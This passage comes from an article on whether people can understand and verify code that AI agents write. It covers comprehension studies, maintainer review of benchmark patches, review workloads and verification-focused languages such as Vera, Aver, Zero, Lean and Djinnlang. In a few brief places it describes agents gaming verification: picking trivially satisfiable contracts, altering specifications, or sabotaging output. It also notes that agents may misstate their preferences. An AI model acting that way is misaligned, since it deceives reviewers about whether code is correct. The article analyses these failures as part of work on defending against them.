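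Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment with 21 participants that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI, though a study that small could easily miss a moderate effect. In another, with 15 participants, an AI assistant helped people complete more of their work on an existing program but didn't improve their understanding of it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports the same pattern in controlled learning experiments more widely, in which AI help can raise performance at the time but leave later unaided ability flat or lower. It does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. That caution is justified, because a quiz taken minutes after a task can't show what a developer will know after two years on a project.

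The loss may also depend on what people expect to happen next. In three experiments by Oertel and colleagues, each with 172 people, participants could hand part of a mental task to an outside aid. Doing so improved their performance but lowered their scores on a surprise memory test. When the researchers warned people about the test and made them use the aid, the harm almost disappeared. If programming works the same way, a sign-off rule that warns contributors they must defend a patch could help them understand it. But these experiments tested memory, and participants worked without deadlines or managers.

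### Finding faults in generated code

Oertel and colleagues tested whether people are as good at checking generated code as code they wrote themselves. Each of their 35 participants, a mix of students, academic staff and professional developers, wrote one short piece of Java by hand and produced another with a chat assistant. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted small faults in both pieces of code and in a prepared solution to the third task, and asked participants to find them. The faults resembled those used in mutation testing, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. The researchers had not told participants that this test was coming, so that they would not study the code unusually closely.

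On average, participants found 11% more faults in code they had written by hand than in AI-generated code, and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the AI assistant and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Only 36% said they understood their own code better, so many may not notice the difference.

An 11% gap is modest, but each task involved only a single method that the participant had produced shortly before. The gap could be larger in a program with hundreds of files, or it could shrink over time, since people forget their own code too. It also concerns only the code's author. A colleague who reviews a change never had the advantage of writing it, so when an agent writes the code, neither person has that advantage.

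Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code may not make them read it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer, by as much as 60% for one complex 25-line passage. But their eyes moved in steps of about the same length with or without the label, which suggests that they did not read labelled code more thoroughly, although many said they did.

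The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many of them people found. Extra time may still help, since an earlier study they cite linked looking longer at faulty code with finding more bugs. Reviewers who trusted AI more concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A trusting reviewer might therefore miss a fault like the one in the transfer function.

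### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

The best evidence that human review adds something beyond automated tests comes from a study by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI models try to fix real problems from open-source projects and automated tests score the fixes. METR had four maintainers from three of those projects review 296 AI-written patches and decide whether they would merge them. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

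For comparison, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each AI model's approval rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so not all of the rejected half were faulty. The maintainers also approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, which shows how much reviewers disagree.

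The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor could have revised a patch after objections. The newest of the five models dated from late 2025, and METR found that recent improvements were partly in code quality, so current agents might do better. The patches were also small. The human-written fixes changed about 17 lines on average, and maintainers may not review a 4,000-line change nearly as well.

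### How many reviewers would it take?

Khojah and colleagues gave reviewers up to ten minutes for each file. The files averaged 77 lines, so reviewers who used the full time covered about 460 lines an hour. Some may have finished early, but reviewing real code is probably slower, because the researchers had removed the connections to other files that reviewers normally have to follow.

Carlini's 16 agents wrote about 100,000 lines of compiler in two weeks, or roughly 450 lines a day each. One person would need about an hour a day to read one agent's output and more than 15 hours a day to read the output of all 16.

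At 460 lines an hour, reading OpenAI's million-line product would have taken about 100 hours a week, the full-time work of two and a half people at 40 hours each. According to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), developers spend 10–15% of their time reviewing code, or four to six hours a week. At that rate, the team would have needed 17 to 25 developers. It never had more than seven engineers, so each would have had to read for over 14 hours a week.

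These figures are too low because they count only the code that remained at the end, and a reviewer also has to read code that a later change replaces. They also don't measure how many faults the readers would find. Still, a bank could afford three full-time reviewers for an important system, so reading all the code is possible. But it is unrealistic to expect a few engineers to do it alongside the rest of their work.

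In the survey that Kerner reported, half of the respondents said each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests than before AI tools arrived, and 45% said review capacity was their biggest bottleneck. Only 14% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

One response is to help reviewers decide where to look. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) says that a reviewer usually knows which parts of the code a colleague understands well and which parts they tend to rush. Code from a language model looks equally confident on every line, so a reviewer has to suspect all of it. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, proposes marking the riskier passages. It developed the idea with 17 practitioners and surveyed 43 more software professionals. The results show that people want such a tool, but they don't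 show that it would help them find faults.

### Could agents do the reviewing?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) calls human review of agents' code "a dead end". It argues that people approve changes because the code looks right and the tests pass, and that they rarely catch deep logic errors. It proposes that a separate agent review each change and call in a person only when it is unsure or the risk is high.

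The paper plausibly claims that people rubber-stamp large changes, but it goes too far in saying that human review provides "no genuine assurance". The maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed every test, some because the code didn't work. These maintainers were experts reviewing small changes, and that kind of review is worth keeping.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did. Busy developers may ignore good suggestions, so the low adoption rate doesn't prove that the AI's advice was wrong, but it does limit how many bugs that advice can prevent.

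The same study found that over 95% of agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code. People also asked questions to understand the change and shared knowledge about the project. If Naur was right, these conversations keep a program alive by spreading its theory to a second person. A team that gives all its reviewing to agents might catch as many bugs but lose this way of spreading the theory.

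### Is the code itself harder to change?

A programmer may struggle to change AI-written code because the code is bad, or because they never learned how it works. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested the first possibility with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application with an AI assistant, and others without one. New participants then received one of these versions at random and had to extend it without AI.

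The second group took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the code they received had been written with AI. Any benefit or harm to their work from AI was too small for the experiment to detect reliably. In the first stage, the median completion time was about 31% shorter for people who used AI.

This is good evidence against the idea that AI help inevitably produces unmaintainable code. But everyone in the second stage was new to the code, so the experiment couldn't measure what a company loses when its own developers become unfamiliar with their program. Its result is therefore compatible with that of Oertel and colleagues, who found a loss of understanding in the code's author.

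Borg and colleagues also ran their experiment in late 2024, before agents were common, so people had guided the AI closely. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that most research on the quality of AI-written code uses controlled settings, which reveal less about whether the code survives the months after it is merged. METR's maintainers objected to the quality of many patches, which might mean problems later, but they didn't have to maintain those patches. It is reasonable to think that programs become harder to change when agents write the code on their own, but this is largely untested.

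### Asking the agent to explain

An agent can explain unfamiliar code to a developer on request, which no document could do in 1985. This is the strongest reply to Naur, who thought that newcomers learned a program's theory by working closely with people who already had it, asking them questions and being corrected. An agent that has read the whole program can answer questions at any time, and perhaps it can fill the role of the original authors.

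In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked about it got the highest average score of any group using AI. Two people are too few to prove much, but Oertel and colleagues report that participants in the 15-person experiment who frequently checked the AI's work understood the program much better. They also cite a 16-person study in which a graph of the parts of an agent-written project shifted developers' understanding towards how those parts fit together. So it seems possible to have AI write a program and still come to understand it, though this uses up some of the time saved.

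Many developers won't spend that time if the agent can also do the repair. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one developer said of bugs that "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The agent finds and fixes the fault, and the developer runs the regression tests, which check that old features still work. According to the study, this lets the team work around its comprehension debt without reducing it, and makes the team more dependent on AI. That may be sensible for a small internal tool, but it is a bad position for someone who has to explain a serious failure to a court or a regulator within days, especially if the agent's first two repairs made things worse.

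An agent's explanation can also be wrong, because it may describe what the code was supposed to do instead of what it does. For example, the explanation that the transfer function "moves money between two accounts and refuses if there isn't enough" sounds right but leaves out both faults. A developer who can't follow the code has no way to notice them. A solver could have caught the self-transfer fault if the agent had written its explanation as a contract.

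## Languages and frameworks built for checking agents' code: Vera, Aver, Zero and Lean

Language designers were removing features to make code easier to check long before coding agents existed. SPARK, which British researchers developed from the language Ada in the 1980s for safety-critical software, restricts features that confuse analysis and lets engineers attach contracts to functions. It also stops a caller from passing the same variable as two inputs that a function changes. If the bank's transfer function received the accounts themselves and not just account numbers, SPARK would reject a transfer from an account to itself. Mark Marron's Bosque, a Microsoft research language from 2019, goes further and removes loops. Marron argues in *Toward Programming Languages for Reasoning* (2024) that people, symbolic tools such as solvers, and AI agents all have to reason about code, and that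 one design could make this easier for all three. Loops are particularly hard for symbolic tools, people tend to overlook special cases, and all three have trouble with data that many parts of a program can change.

### Ronacher's case for a language for agents

In *A Language For Agents* (2026), Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, argues that many languages save typing but make code less clear. They let a programmer leave out a value's type because the compiler can work it out, but then reviewers have to work it out too. When agents do the typing, longer code takes very little extra effort, so it is worth writing if it makes review less ambiguous.

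Ronacher used to think the amount of existing code would keep the established languages in place. He changed his mind partly because an agent can now take a library written in one language and rewrite it in another. He needed an Ethernet driver in JavaScript, and found it easier to have an agent rewrite one than to connect his program to an existing driver in Rust, C or Go. Such rewrites make it practical to start a project in a language with few libraries. But they also give the team more code to check, and a rewritten library won't automatically receive the original's security fixes.

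Most of Ronacher's requests follow from how agents read code. An agent often loads only a few files and finds the rest with a text search, so it does best when each part of a program makes sense on its own. In Go, programmers normally write a package's name in front of anything they use from it, so an agent can easily find where the code comes from. Aliases, which give one thing several names, make searching harder. So do macros, which generate code that doesn't appear in the file.

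Ronacher also wants functions to declare their side effects, meaning anything they do besides returning a value, such as reading the clock or writing to a database. In his example, a function that issues login tokens declares that it needs the time and a source of random numbers, and a formatting tool adds the same declaration to every function that calls it. A test can then supply a fixed time and predictable numbers, so it gives the same result on every run. In a heating controller, an agent would see from such a declaration that its tests need a temperature sensor, and might then try one that returns no reading.

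Many languages report errors through exceptions, which interrupt the program when something fails. Ronacher finds that agents catch every exception they can, log it and then recover badly, so he leans towards returning errors as ordinary results that the calling code must handle. He also wants a single command the agent can run to check whether the code is acceptable. In TypeScript, code that fails type checks can often still run, which misleads the agent.

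These are one programmer's observations from early 2026, and better models may already have overcome some of the problems. Ronacher suggests measuring how many edits and attempts an agent needs for common tasks in each language, but he gives no figures. The faulty transfer function could satisfy all his requests, because none of them requires a statement of what the code is supposed to do.

### How Vera works

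Vera, a language that Alasdair Allan began publishing in February 2026, makes that statement compulsory by requiring every function to have a contract and a list of its side effects. Allan (2026), in *Vera*, sums up the aim as "The model doesn't need to be right, it needs to be checkable."

The main example in Vera's documentation is a function that divides one whole number by another. The explanations after the dashes are additions.

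```
public fn safe_divide(@Int, @Int -> @Int)   -- two whole numbers in, one out
  requires(@Int.1 != 0)                     -- the first input is not zero
  ensures(@Int.result == @Int.0 / @Int.1)   -- result = second input / first input
  effects(pure)                             -- no side effects
{
  @Int.0 / @Int.1                           -- do the division
}
```

In the opening line, `public` lets other parts of the program call the function. The inputs have types but no names, so the code refers to them by counting backwards. `@Int.0` is the most recent whole number and `@Int.1` is the one before it. Because the inputs are ordered from left to right, `@Int.0` is the second input and `@Int.1` is the first.

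The `requires` line is the "before" part of the contract, which Vera checks wherever other code calls the function. The `ensures` line is the "after" part, which a solver called Z3 proves. The word `pure` means that the function only calculates, so Vera would reject a body that contacted a server. The last line of code does the division.

Suppose an agent writes a second function that shares a sum of money among some people:

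```
private fn share(@Int, @Int -> @Int)        -- the total, then the number of people
  requires(true)
  ensures(true)
  effects(pure)
{
  safe_divide(@Int.0, @Int.1)
}
```

The condition `true` always holds, so this contract allows any inputs, including zero people, and the verifier rejects the call to `safe_divide`. The agent can fix it by writing `requires(@Int.0 != 0)`, but then every function that calls `share` has to show that the number of people isn't zero. This requirement passes from caller to caller until it reaches the code where the number enters the program, perhaps from a web form, and that code has to test for zero. The verifier finds the problem even if nobody thinks to test an empty group.

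If the agent leaves out the contract, the compiler reports error E001. The message explains what is missing and why Vera requires it, gives an example fix, and names the relevant chapter of the manual. An agent can also get errors as structured data. If it can't determine what to write in one place, it can put a question mark there, and Vera reports the type required and the values available.

The list of effects is easier for a person to use than the contract. One of Allan's example functions searches the web and uses a language model to summarise the results, so it must declare both `Http` and `Inference`. Any function that calls it must declare them too. A reviewer who finds `Http` on a function that should only calculate wages knows to ask why. The declaration doesn't show which server the function contacts or what it sends.

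Z3 can settle contracts about arithmetic, comparisons and simple logic automatically. When it can't decide one, Vera turns the contract into a check that happens while the program runs. The web search example requires the search text not to be empty, but Z3 can't decide even this, because Vera measures text in bytes and Z3 can't. The verifier reports how many contracts it proved and how many it left to be checked at run time. Both numbers matter to a team, because a proof rules out a failure in advance, while a failed check stops the program. Stopping a heating controller could prevent a fire, but it could also leave the house cold.

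A proof in Vera also depends on Z3, on Vera's young compiler and on the software that runs the finished program. The *Vera Language Reference* contradicts itself about the size of an `Int`, describing it in one place as unlimited and in another as a 64-bit number, which can't exceed about nine quintillion. The verifier checks for numbers that grow too large, but agents learn Vera from this document, so the contradiction could still mislead them.

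### Programs without names

Ted Neward's catalogue of languages lists Vera as the only one of its kind to drop variable names. Allan's reason is that language models choose misleading names, reuse names incorrectly and lose track of which name goes with which value. Vera uses numbers instead, which removes these mistakes, but Vera's own reference calls the order of the numbers "the most common source of bugs" in Vera programs. The reference tells agents to print a table of the numbers before they write a contract with several inputs of one type.

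The division example shows why. Most people would write `safe_divide(10, 2)` to divide ten by two and expect 5. Vera returns 0, because the function divides the second input by the first, and two divided by ten rounds down to zero. `safe_divide(10, 0)` looks like a division by zero but passes every check, because it divides zero by ten. The contract can't expose this mix-up because its `ensures` line only repeats the calculation. Another example in a May copy of the language reference, `safe_div`, takes its inputs in the usual order, so readers can't rely on one convention.

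Editing the code can also introduce errors that the solver misses. Suppose a function takes a balance and then an amount, and both its contract and its body calculate the new balance as `@Int.1 - @Int.0`. An agent then adds a fee as a third number at the end, so `@Int.0` now refers to the fee and `@Int.1` to the amount. If the agent doesn't renumber the old lines, a balance of 100, an amount of 30 and a fee of 2 give 28 instead of 68. The solver reports no error, because the contract has changed in the same way as the code. In a language with names, the old line would still subtract the amount from the balance. It would ignore the fee, but a contract that mentioned the fee could catch that.

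Names also help people. In a 2017 experiment by Johannes Hofmeister, Janet Siegmund and Daniel Holt, professional programmers found faults about 19% faster when variable names were whole words than when they were single letters or abbreviations. Numbers that change meaning as new values appear are probably harder to follow than letters. They also make the text searches Ronacher wants to make easier less useful, since a search for `@Int.0` would find nearly every function in the program.

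An agent can restore some meaning by giving each input its own type. If a transfer took a `Source` and a `Target`, the code would refer to `@Source.0` and `@Target.0`, and the type checker would reject a call that swapped them. This is better than ordinary names, which nothing checks, but the agent has to define the types. A display tool could also show names to human readers, but the agent would have to supply them, so the naming mistakes Vera was meant to prevent could return in the only version people read.

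### What Aver and Zero do differently

Szymon Teżewski, who publishes as jasisz, designed Aver, another language for AI to write. Unlike Vera, it keeps variable names. Aver has no loops, exceptions, anonymous functions, `if` statements or variables that can change. Code chooses between cases with a `match` expression, and the checker makes sure that none is missing. A function can include a one-sentence description in its definition, and it must list its effects in more detail than in Vera, such as `Http.get` for fetching a web page.

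Every non-trivial function without side effects also needs a `verify` block, which lists sample inputs and their expected results. Despite the name, these are tests. In Teżewski's own example, a function decides whether to trust some code from two yes-or-no answers, but the block covers only three of the four combinations. The function also handles the fourth correctly, but a reader couldn't tell that from the block alone. Later versions of Aver go further, with documented support for Lean and for Dafny, a language with solver-checked contracts. The toolchain can also record what a program receives from outside and replay it, so an agent can reproduce a failure exactly.

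Teżewski reports that the agents that tried Aver called it a straitjacket, "but in a good way". This is weak evidence, and Ronacher warns that agents will lie about what they want. Teżewski also had Claude and Codex write the program that runs Aver code, and can't verify all of it. So people who rely on Aver to make AI-written code checkable also rely on AI-written code that nobody has fully checked.

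Zero, an experimental language from the web hosting company Vercel, focuses on helping agents write and repair code. Vercel engineer Chris Tate built it for the same low-level jobs as C and Rust, and it had reached version 0.1.1 by mid-May 2026. Zero forbids hidden memory allocation and background tasks that start implicitly, and functions must declare their effects. Its compiler reports each error as structured data, with a fixed code and details of a possible repair, so agents shouldn't have to interpret messages written for people. An agent can also request a plan of the fixes. But a program that compiles after a repair can still be wrong, and declaring effects wouldn't expose either fault in the transfer function. Vercel warns against using Zero with sensitive data.

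Some of these features make code easier to check at the expense of the agent that writes it or the person who reads it:

| Feature | Agent writing | Machine checking | Person reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured errors (Vera, Zero) | Quicker repairs | No difference | No difference |
| Declared effects (Vera, Aver, Zero) | Shows what tests must supply | Finds undeclared effects | Shows what the code can touch |
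| Compulsory contracts (Vera) | More to write | Gives the solver something to prove | May replace reading the body |
| Numbered references (Vera) | Swaps naming errors for numbering errors | Little difference | Hides what values mean |
| No changeable variables (Aver) | Less familiar style | Much simpler analysis | A value means the same thing throughout |
| Compulsory examples (Aver) | More to write | Tests a few inputs | Shows typical behaviour |

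### Can models write a language they have never seen?

The obvious objection to these languages is that models learned to program from existing code, and very little of it is in Vera, Aver or Zero. Ronacher agrees that agents do far better in a language they saw in training, but he argues that other things matter too. Agents had seen little of Zig, which also changes quickly, yet he found the results passable once he pointed the agent to the right documentation. With Swift, they struggled with the tools for building Mac and iPhone apps despite having seen plenty of the language. A new language could also borrow familiar syntax so that the model has less to learn.

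Allan's *VeraBench* (2026) tested the objection by giving six models the Vera manual and 50 short problems. The models also solved the problems in Python and TypeScript. These are the shares of programs that ran and produced the right output:

| Model | Python | TypeScript | Vera | Vera's lead over Python, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 86% | 91% | 100% | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 96% | 91% | −5 |
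| Kimi K2 Turbo | 88% | 79% | 83% | −5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 96% | 88% | −8 |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 83% | 78% | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 88% | 79% | −17 |

Averaged over all six models, Vera scored about 87%, Python 93% and TypeScript 89%. Vera's score is impressive for a language none of the models had seen in training, and it suggests that a manual can make up for much of the missing data. But the results don't show that Vera helps models write correct code, since five of the six did better in Python than in Vera, and only the two Kimi models did better in Vera than in TypeScript.

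The results are too noisy to support Allan's conclusion that language design matters more than the amount of training data. Each model attempted the 50 problems only once, and a model that succeeds 90% of the time would usually score between 82% and 98% by chance. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 83% in Vera and 79% in TypeScript in an earlier run, but 79% in Vera and 88% in TypeScript in the later one.

The benchmark also uses short problems, where Vera's features should matter least. Allan's main argument for the language is that models lose track of a large program's rules. The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably do better in all three languages. The scores also can't show whether dropping names helped, because that would require testing a second version of Vera that has names but is otherwise the same.

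In a harder version of the test, the models had to work out the contracts themselves from a plain-language description. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91% to 50%, while Kimi K2.5 stayed at 100%. This version is closer to how a team would use Vera, because people who ask for a feature rarely supply a formal contract.

Malte Ubl, Vercel's chief technology officer, described an experiment in rewriting Bun, a large program that runs JavaScript, in Zero. After about 22 hours, the new version passed 98.7% of the tests. That pace suggests that a lack of training data on a language needn't prevent agents from writing a large program in it. However, Bun already existed, so the agents had something to copy and a way to check their work. Carlini's agents had the same advantage with GCC when they built their compiler.

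The Kempner Institute's *Formal Disco* (2026) reports that models, especially those that anyone can download, still struggle with languages that support formal verification, largely because people have written relatively few verified programs to train on. The Institute's researchers are building collections of such programs from scratch. This is easier than for most kinds of code, because the verifier can reject programs that don't meet their contracts. It can't reject programs that meet a worthless contract, so the collections also need good contracts.

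It is harder to prepare human reviewers for a new language than to prepare agents. Vera had been through 127 releases by April 2026, about two months after it appeared. An agent can load the latest manual each time it starts work, but a human reviewer would have to keep relearning the language. A bank hiring engineers to check payment software written in Vera would find almost nobody who already knew the language.

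### Types in familiar languages

The evidence is stronger for ordinary types, which come with languages people already know. In 2017 Zheng Gao, Christian Bird and Earl Barr took bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects, added type annotations to the faulty code, and found that a type checker would have caught 15% of them. All of the bugs had got past whatever tests and review the projects used, so 15% is a useful gain for a check that runs in seconds. But people wrote that code, and the share could be higher or lower for agents.

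A type checker can also guide a model while it writes. A language model produces code one token at a time, choosing each from a list of likely candidates. In type-constrained generation, a second program removes any candidate that would make a well-typed result impossible. Suppose the model has written `let total: number = account.` and its most likely next tokens are `balance`, which is a number, and `owner`, which is text. The second program can't remove `owner` just because it is text, since the model might go on to write `owner.length`, which is a number. It has to search for a continuation that gives a number, and remove `owner` only if none exists.

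Niels Mündler and colleagues built this for TypeScript in 2025. On short programming exercises, it cut compilation errors by more than half and raised the share of correct programs. But a program can have correct types and still give the wrong answer, as the transfer function does, so the method can't remove most logic errors. It also needs access to the model's list of candidates, which companies selling models over the internet generally don't give customers. Most agents can get much of the benefit by running the compiler and fixing what it reports.

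### Who decides what the contract says?

Vera rejects a function without a contract, but accepts one whose contract guarantees only `true`. Its testing command does label such contracts as trivial. A contract that looks more thorough can be nearly as weak. In SLOP, another language with compulsory contracts, the contract for an example bank transfer requires the accounts to differ, the amount to be at least one, and the source to hold enough money. These conditions rule out both faults in the transfer function. The contract also requires the two balances to add up to the same total after the transfer as before. But a function that issued a receipt and moved no money would meet this contract, as would one that moved the money in the wrong direction.

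An agent that has to produce a proof may choose a contract like this because it is easy to satisfy. Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues (2026) call this "vibe verification" in *PDD Kit*. They argue that a model that writes its own specification tends to pick statements that pass the verifier but rule out almost nothing. A proof of the wrong specification is then worse than no proof, because it looks like assurance.

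A prototype from GitHub Next and Microsoft Research adds contracts to Rust, an existing language, through a tool called Verus, so any Rust programmer can still read the code. An agent first asks the team what the software should do and records the answers in plain language, for example that only administrators' accounts get administrator access. Two people must approve this record before the agent writes the code. Verus then proves that the code meets the requirements that could be turned into contracts, and tests cover the rest. If the contracts contradict each other, the question goes back to the team. Each result is marked as proved or tested.

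The team needs no training in formal methods, which makes the tool much easier to adopt, but the people who approve the plain-language record may be unable to tell whether the contract matches it. A model also checks for gaps, but this helps only if it doesn't share the first model's misunderstanding. It would be safest to include at least one person who can read the contracts.

In Bend, another new language, people write rules for a whole program in a separate file of "laws". In its demonstration, the law for a small game is that no sequence of moves can win it. Somebody asks an agent to let the player leave one side of the board and return on the other, which would break the law. The agent has to add a wall and prove that winning is still impossible before its change can be merged. A law like this covers every function at once, so an agent can't satisfy it by weakening one function's contract.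 The laws block only bugs that break a law somebody wrote, although Bend's website claims that merging a bug is mathematically impossible. The site also suggests asking the agent to write the laws, in which case a person needs to read them carefully.

No language can close this gap completely. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) points out that whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on something outside the program, so an unsuitable specification is hard for a language to fix. *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language* (Hansen, 2026) argues that even if models could write every proof, it would make no difference unless working engineers knew that provable code was possible and were comfortable enough with it to ask for it.

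### A web application in Lean

Lean is best known as a proof assistant, but it is also a general programming language. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes an October 2026 experiment that tested whether Lean could handle everyday software. Under the author's direction, Claude Code wrote a Lean version of RealWorld, a blogging site that programmers build in many languages to compare them. It passed the project's official test suites.

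The server code is 1,033 lines long, compared with 1,267 in TypeScript, 1,371 in Go and 2,396 in C#. A person reading at the pace of the reviewers in Khojah and colleagues' experiment could get through it in a little over two hours. This estimate excludes the eleven libraries the code relies on, most of which AI also wrote.

Different parts of the application have very different levels of assurance:

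| Kind of check | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Types, on every build | For example, links and the code behind them agree on what kind of value an address contains |
| Proofs, on every build | A few stated properties of the application, and others in some of its libraries |
| Official tests | How the website and its programming interface behave |
| No check by Lean | The code in C that the application uses for its database connection and for hashing passwords |

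Butcher, who wrote ten of the eleven libraries, gives examples of the first two in *Formally verified CRUD*. If someone changes a page's address to contain a number instead of a name, Lean immediately flags the function that handles the page and every link that still supplies a name. The HTML library is proved to prevent script injection, an attack in which someone posts a comment containing a program that runs in other readers' browsers. Lean rechecks the proofs on each build, so the build fails if an agent later breaks a proved property.

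Most of the application has no such guarantee. When a visitor asks to delete a comment, for example, the server checks that the visitor has logged in and then passes the request to another function. The page shows the delete button only to the comment's author, but an attacker can send the request without the button. If the other function didn't check who wrote the comment, any logged-in user could delete it, and the type checker would report no error. Lovable's server had the same kind of mistake. A theorem could rule it out, but somebody has to think to state it.

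Leangineering calls the application "somewhat" ready for real users. Lean's web server can handle only a few thousand requests per second in each process, mostly because of a bug whose fix had not yet reached users. Lean also releases a new version every month, which often breaks libraries. Neither problem would matter much to a small site that stays on one version. The bigger worry is that nearly all the code is a few months old and most of it has only one or two contributors, so it probably still contains bugs that appear only in real use. Butcher is more confident. *A complete production webapp in Lean* presents his to-do list application, which includes sign-in and cloud deployment, as ready for production.

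The libraries' instructions tell agents to prove a theorem rather than write a test wherever possible. They also forbid `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a missing proof with only a warning. These rules help, but people still need to read what the agent has proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog's guide to such claims, says more generally that a successful check is an important sign, but if AI wrote the Lean code, somebody has to run further tests before relying on it.

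For rules that nobody can express as a theorem, Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, suggests making the agent leave evidence in a file that lists everything it relied on and explains why it thinks the program follows the rule. An automatic check confirms that the file exists and that nothing it lists has changed. If something has, the check fails until an agent goes through the reasoning again. Other agents can also reread old explanations and may find something the first one missed.

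Until someone proves the rule about deleting comments, a team could use this for it. The file might list the function that deletes a comment, the database query and two tests. If an agent later removed the ownership check from that function, the automatic check would fail and someone would have to look again. But if the agent added a new page that deleted comments in some other way, none of the listed files would change, and the check would pass.

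## Programs kept as specifications that people can read: Djinnlang and verifiable literate programming

A team that uses Vera or Lean can read contracts and theorems first, but it still has to maintain the code. Two research designs from 2026 are meant to spare people from reading code. In Djinnlang, a programmer writes only a specification, and a model produces code that the team can throw away. In verifiable literate programming, a model writes code from an ordinary request, and a tool translates the code into restricted English for the user to correct.

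Both designs deal with vague requests. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Some people would expect 1, 2, 3, 4, while others would expect 1, 3, 4 because the 2 appeared twice. A model has to produce code for one interpretation, and the code will look fine either way.

### A model inside the compiler

Programmers rarely read an ordinary compiler's output, because the compiler follows fixed rules. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) puts a language model into the compiler and uses a verifier to catch the model's mistakes. Here is the paper's complete program for finding the largest number in a list, with comments added.

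```
func max(list: seq<int>) -> r: int   # takes whole numbers, returns r
requires |list| >= 1:                # the list is not empty
    r in list                        # r is one of the numbers
    for x in list:                   # for every number x in the list,
        x <= r                       #   x is no bigger than r
```

The last two lines look like a loop, but they only state a fact about the answer. Nothing in the program explains how to find it. The program goes through four stages:

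1. A translator that works by fixed rules turns the specification into Dafny. It also produces an empty function and a list of statements to prove.
2. A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, writes the function and the proofs.
3. The translator generates the Dafny specification again, in case the agent has changed it, and confirms that every statement is still there word for word. It also looks for commands that make Dafny accept a claim without proof. Dafny then checks the work, and the agent tries again if there are errors.
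4. Dafny's own compiler turns the accepted function into a program that runs.

For `max`, the agent has to prove these statements:

- Every non-empty list has an answer.
- No list has two different answers.
- The agent's function returns an answer that meets the specification.

The rule against two answers is the main new idea. Here *q(x, o)* means "output *o* meets the specification for input *x*". The agent must prove that if *q(x, o₁)* and *q(x, o₂)* are both true for an allowed input *x*, then *o₁ = o₂*. For `max` the proof is short. If two numbers both qualify, each is in the list and at least as big as everything in it, so neither is bigger than the other and they are equal. Without the line `r in list`, the specification would accept 7 or any larger number as the answer for the list 3, 7, 5, and the proof would be impossible.

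Because each input has only one acceptable output, two agents can write completely different code that gives the same results. A team can therefore delete the code and have another model write it again. Henniger and colleagues also see the rule as protection against a model that tries to sabotage its work, since the model can't choose what the program outputs.

Nobody has to trust the agent, but the specification must match what the programmer meant. The translator, Dafny and its solver must also work correctly, along with any existing Dafny code that the specification refers to and some unverified code that connects the program to the outside world.

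### Gaps and contradictions

The rule catches some weak specifications that people miss. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny for finding the items two lists have in common. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", although an empty result always satisfied it. Djinnlang would reject it because, if the two lists share only the number 2, an empty result and a result containing 2 both qualify.

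The requirement that an answer exists catches contradictions in a specification. Suppose a bank specifies its transfer function in Djinnlang by stating the new balances of the source and target accounts. If an account holding 100 transfers 30 to itself, its new balance has to be both 70 and 130. No balance can be both, so the specification fails.

The specification would at first allow a negative amount, because moving −50 between two different accounts has exactly one result. But suppose the bank also writes that no account may end below zero. Moving −50 to a target that holds 30 would leave it at −20, which contradicts the new line. The specification then fails until somebody rules out negative amounts. Henniger and colleagues therefore advise programmers to state their beliefs in as many ways as they can, although the usual advice is to avoid repetition. While drafting a specification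 for Djinnlang's own translator, they found four bugs in the draft through proofs that could not succeed.

None of this catches a specification that is unambiguous but wrong, such as one that gives 1, 2, 3, 4 when its writer wanted 1, 3, 4. Also, if the agent finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the programmer gets only a timeout and can't tell whether the specification is contradictory, the proof is hard or the model is too weak. This did not happen with any of the four programs the researchers compiled.

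### Turning code back into English

Verifiable literate programming starts with the code and works back to something people can read. It is named after Donald Knuth's literate programming of 1984, in which programmers wrote explanations for human readers alongside their code. Yuan, Lu and colleagues designed it partly for people who can't program (*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, 2026).

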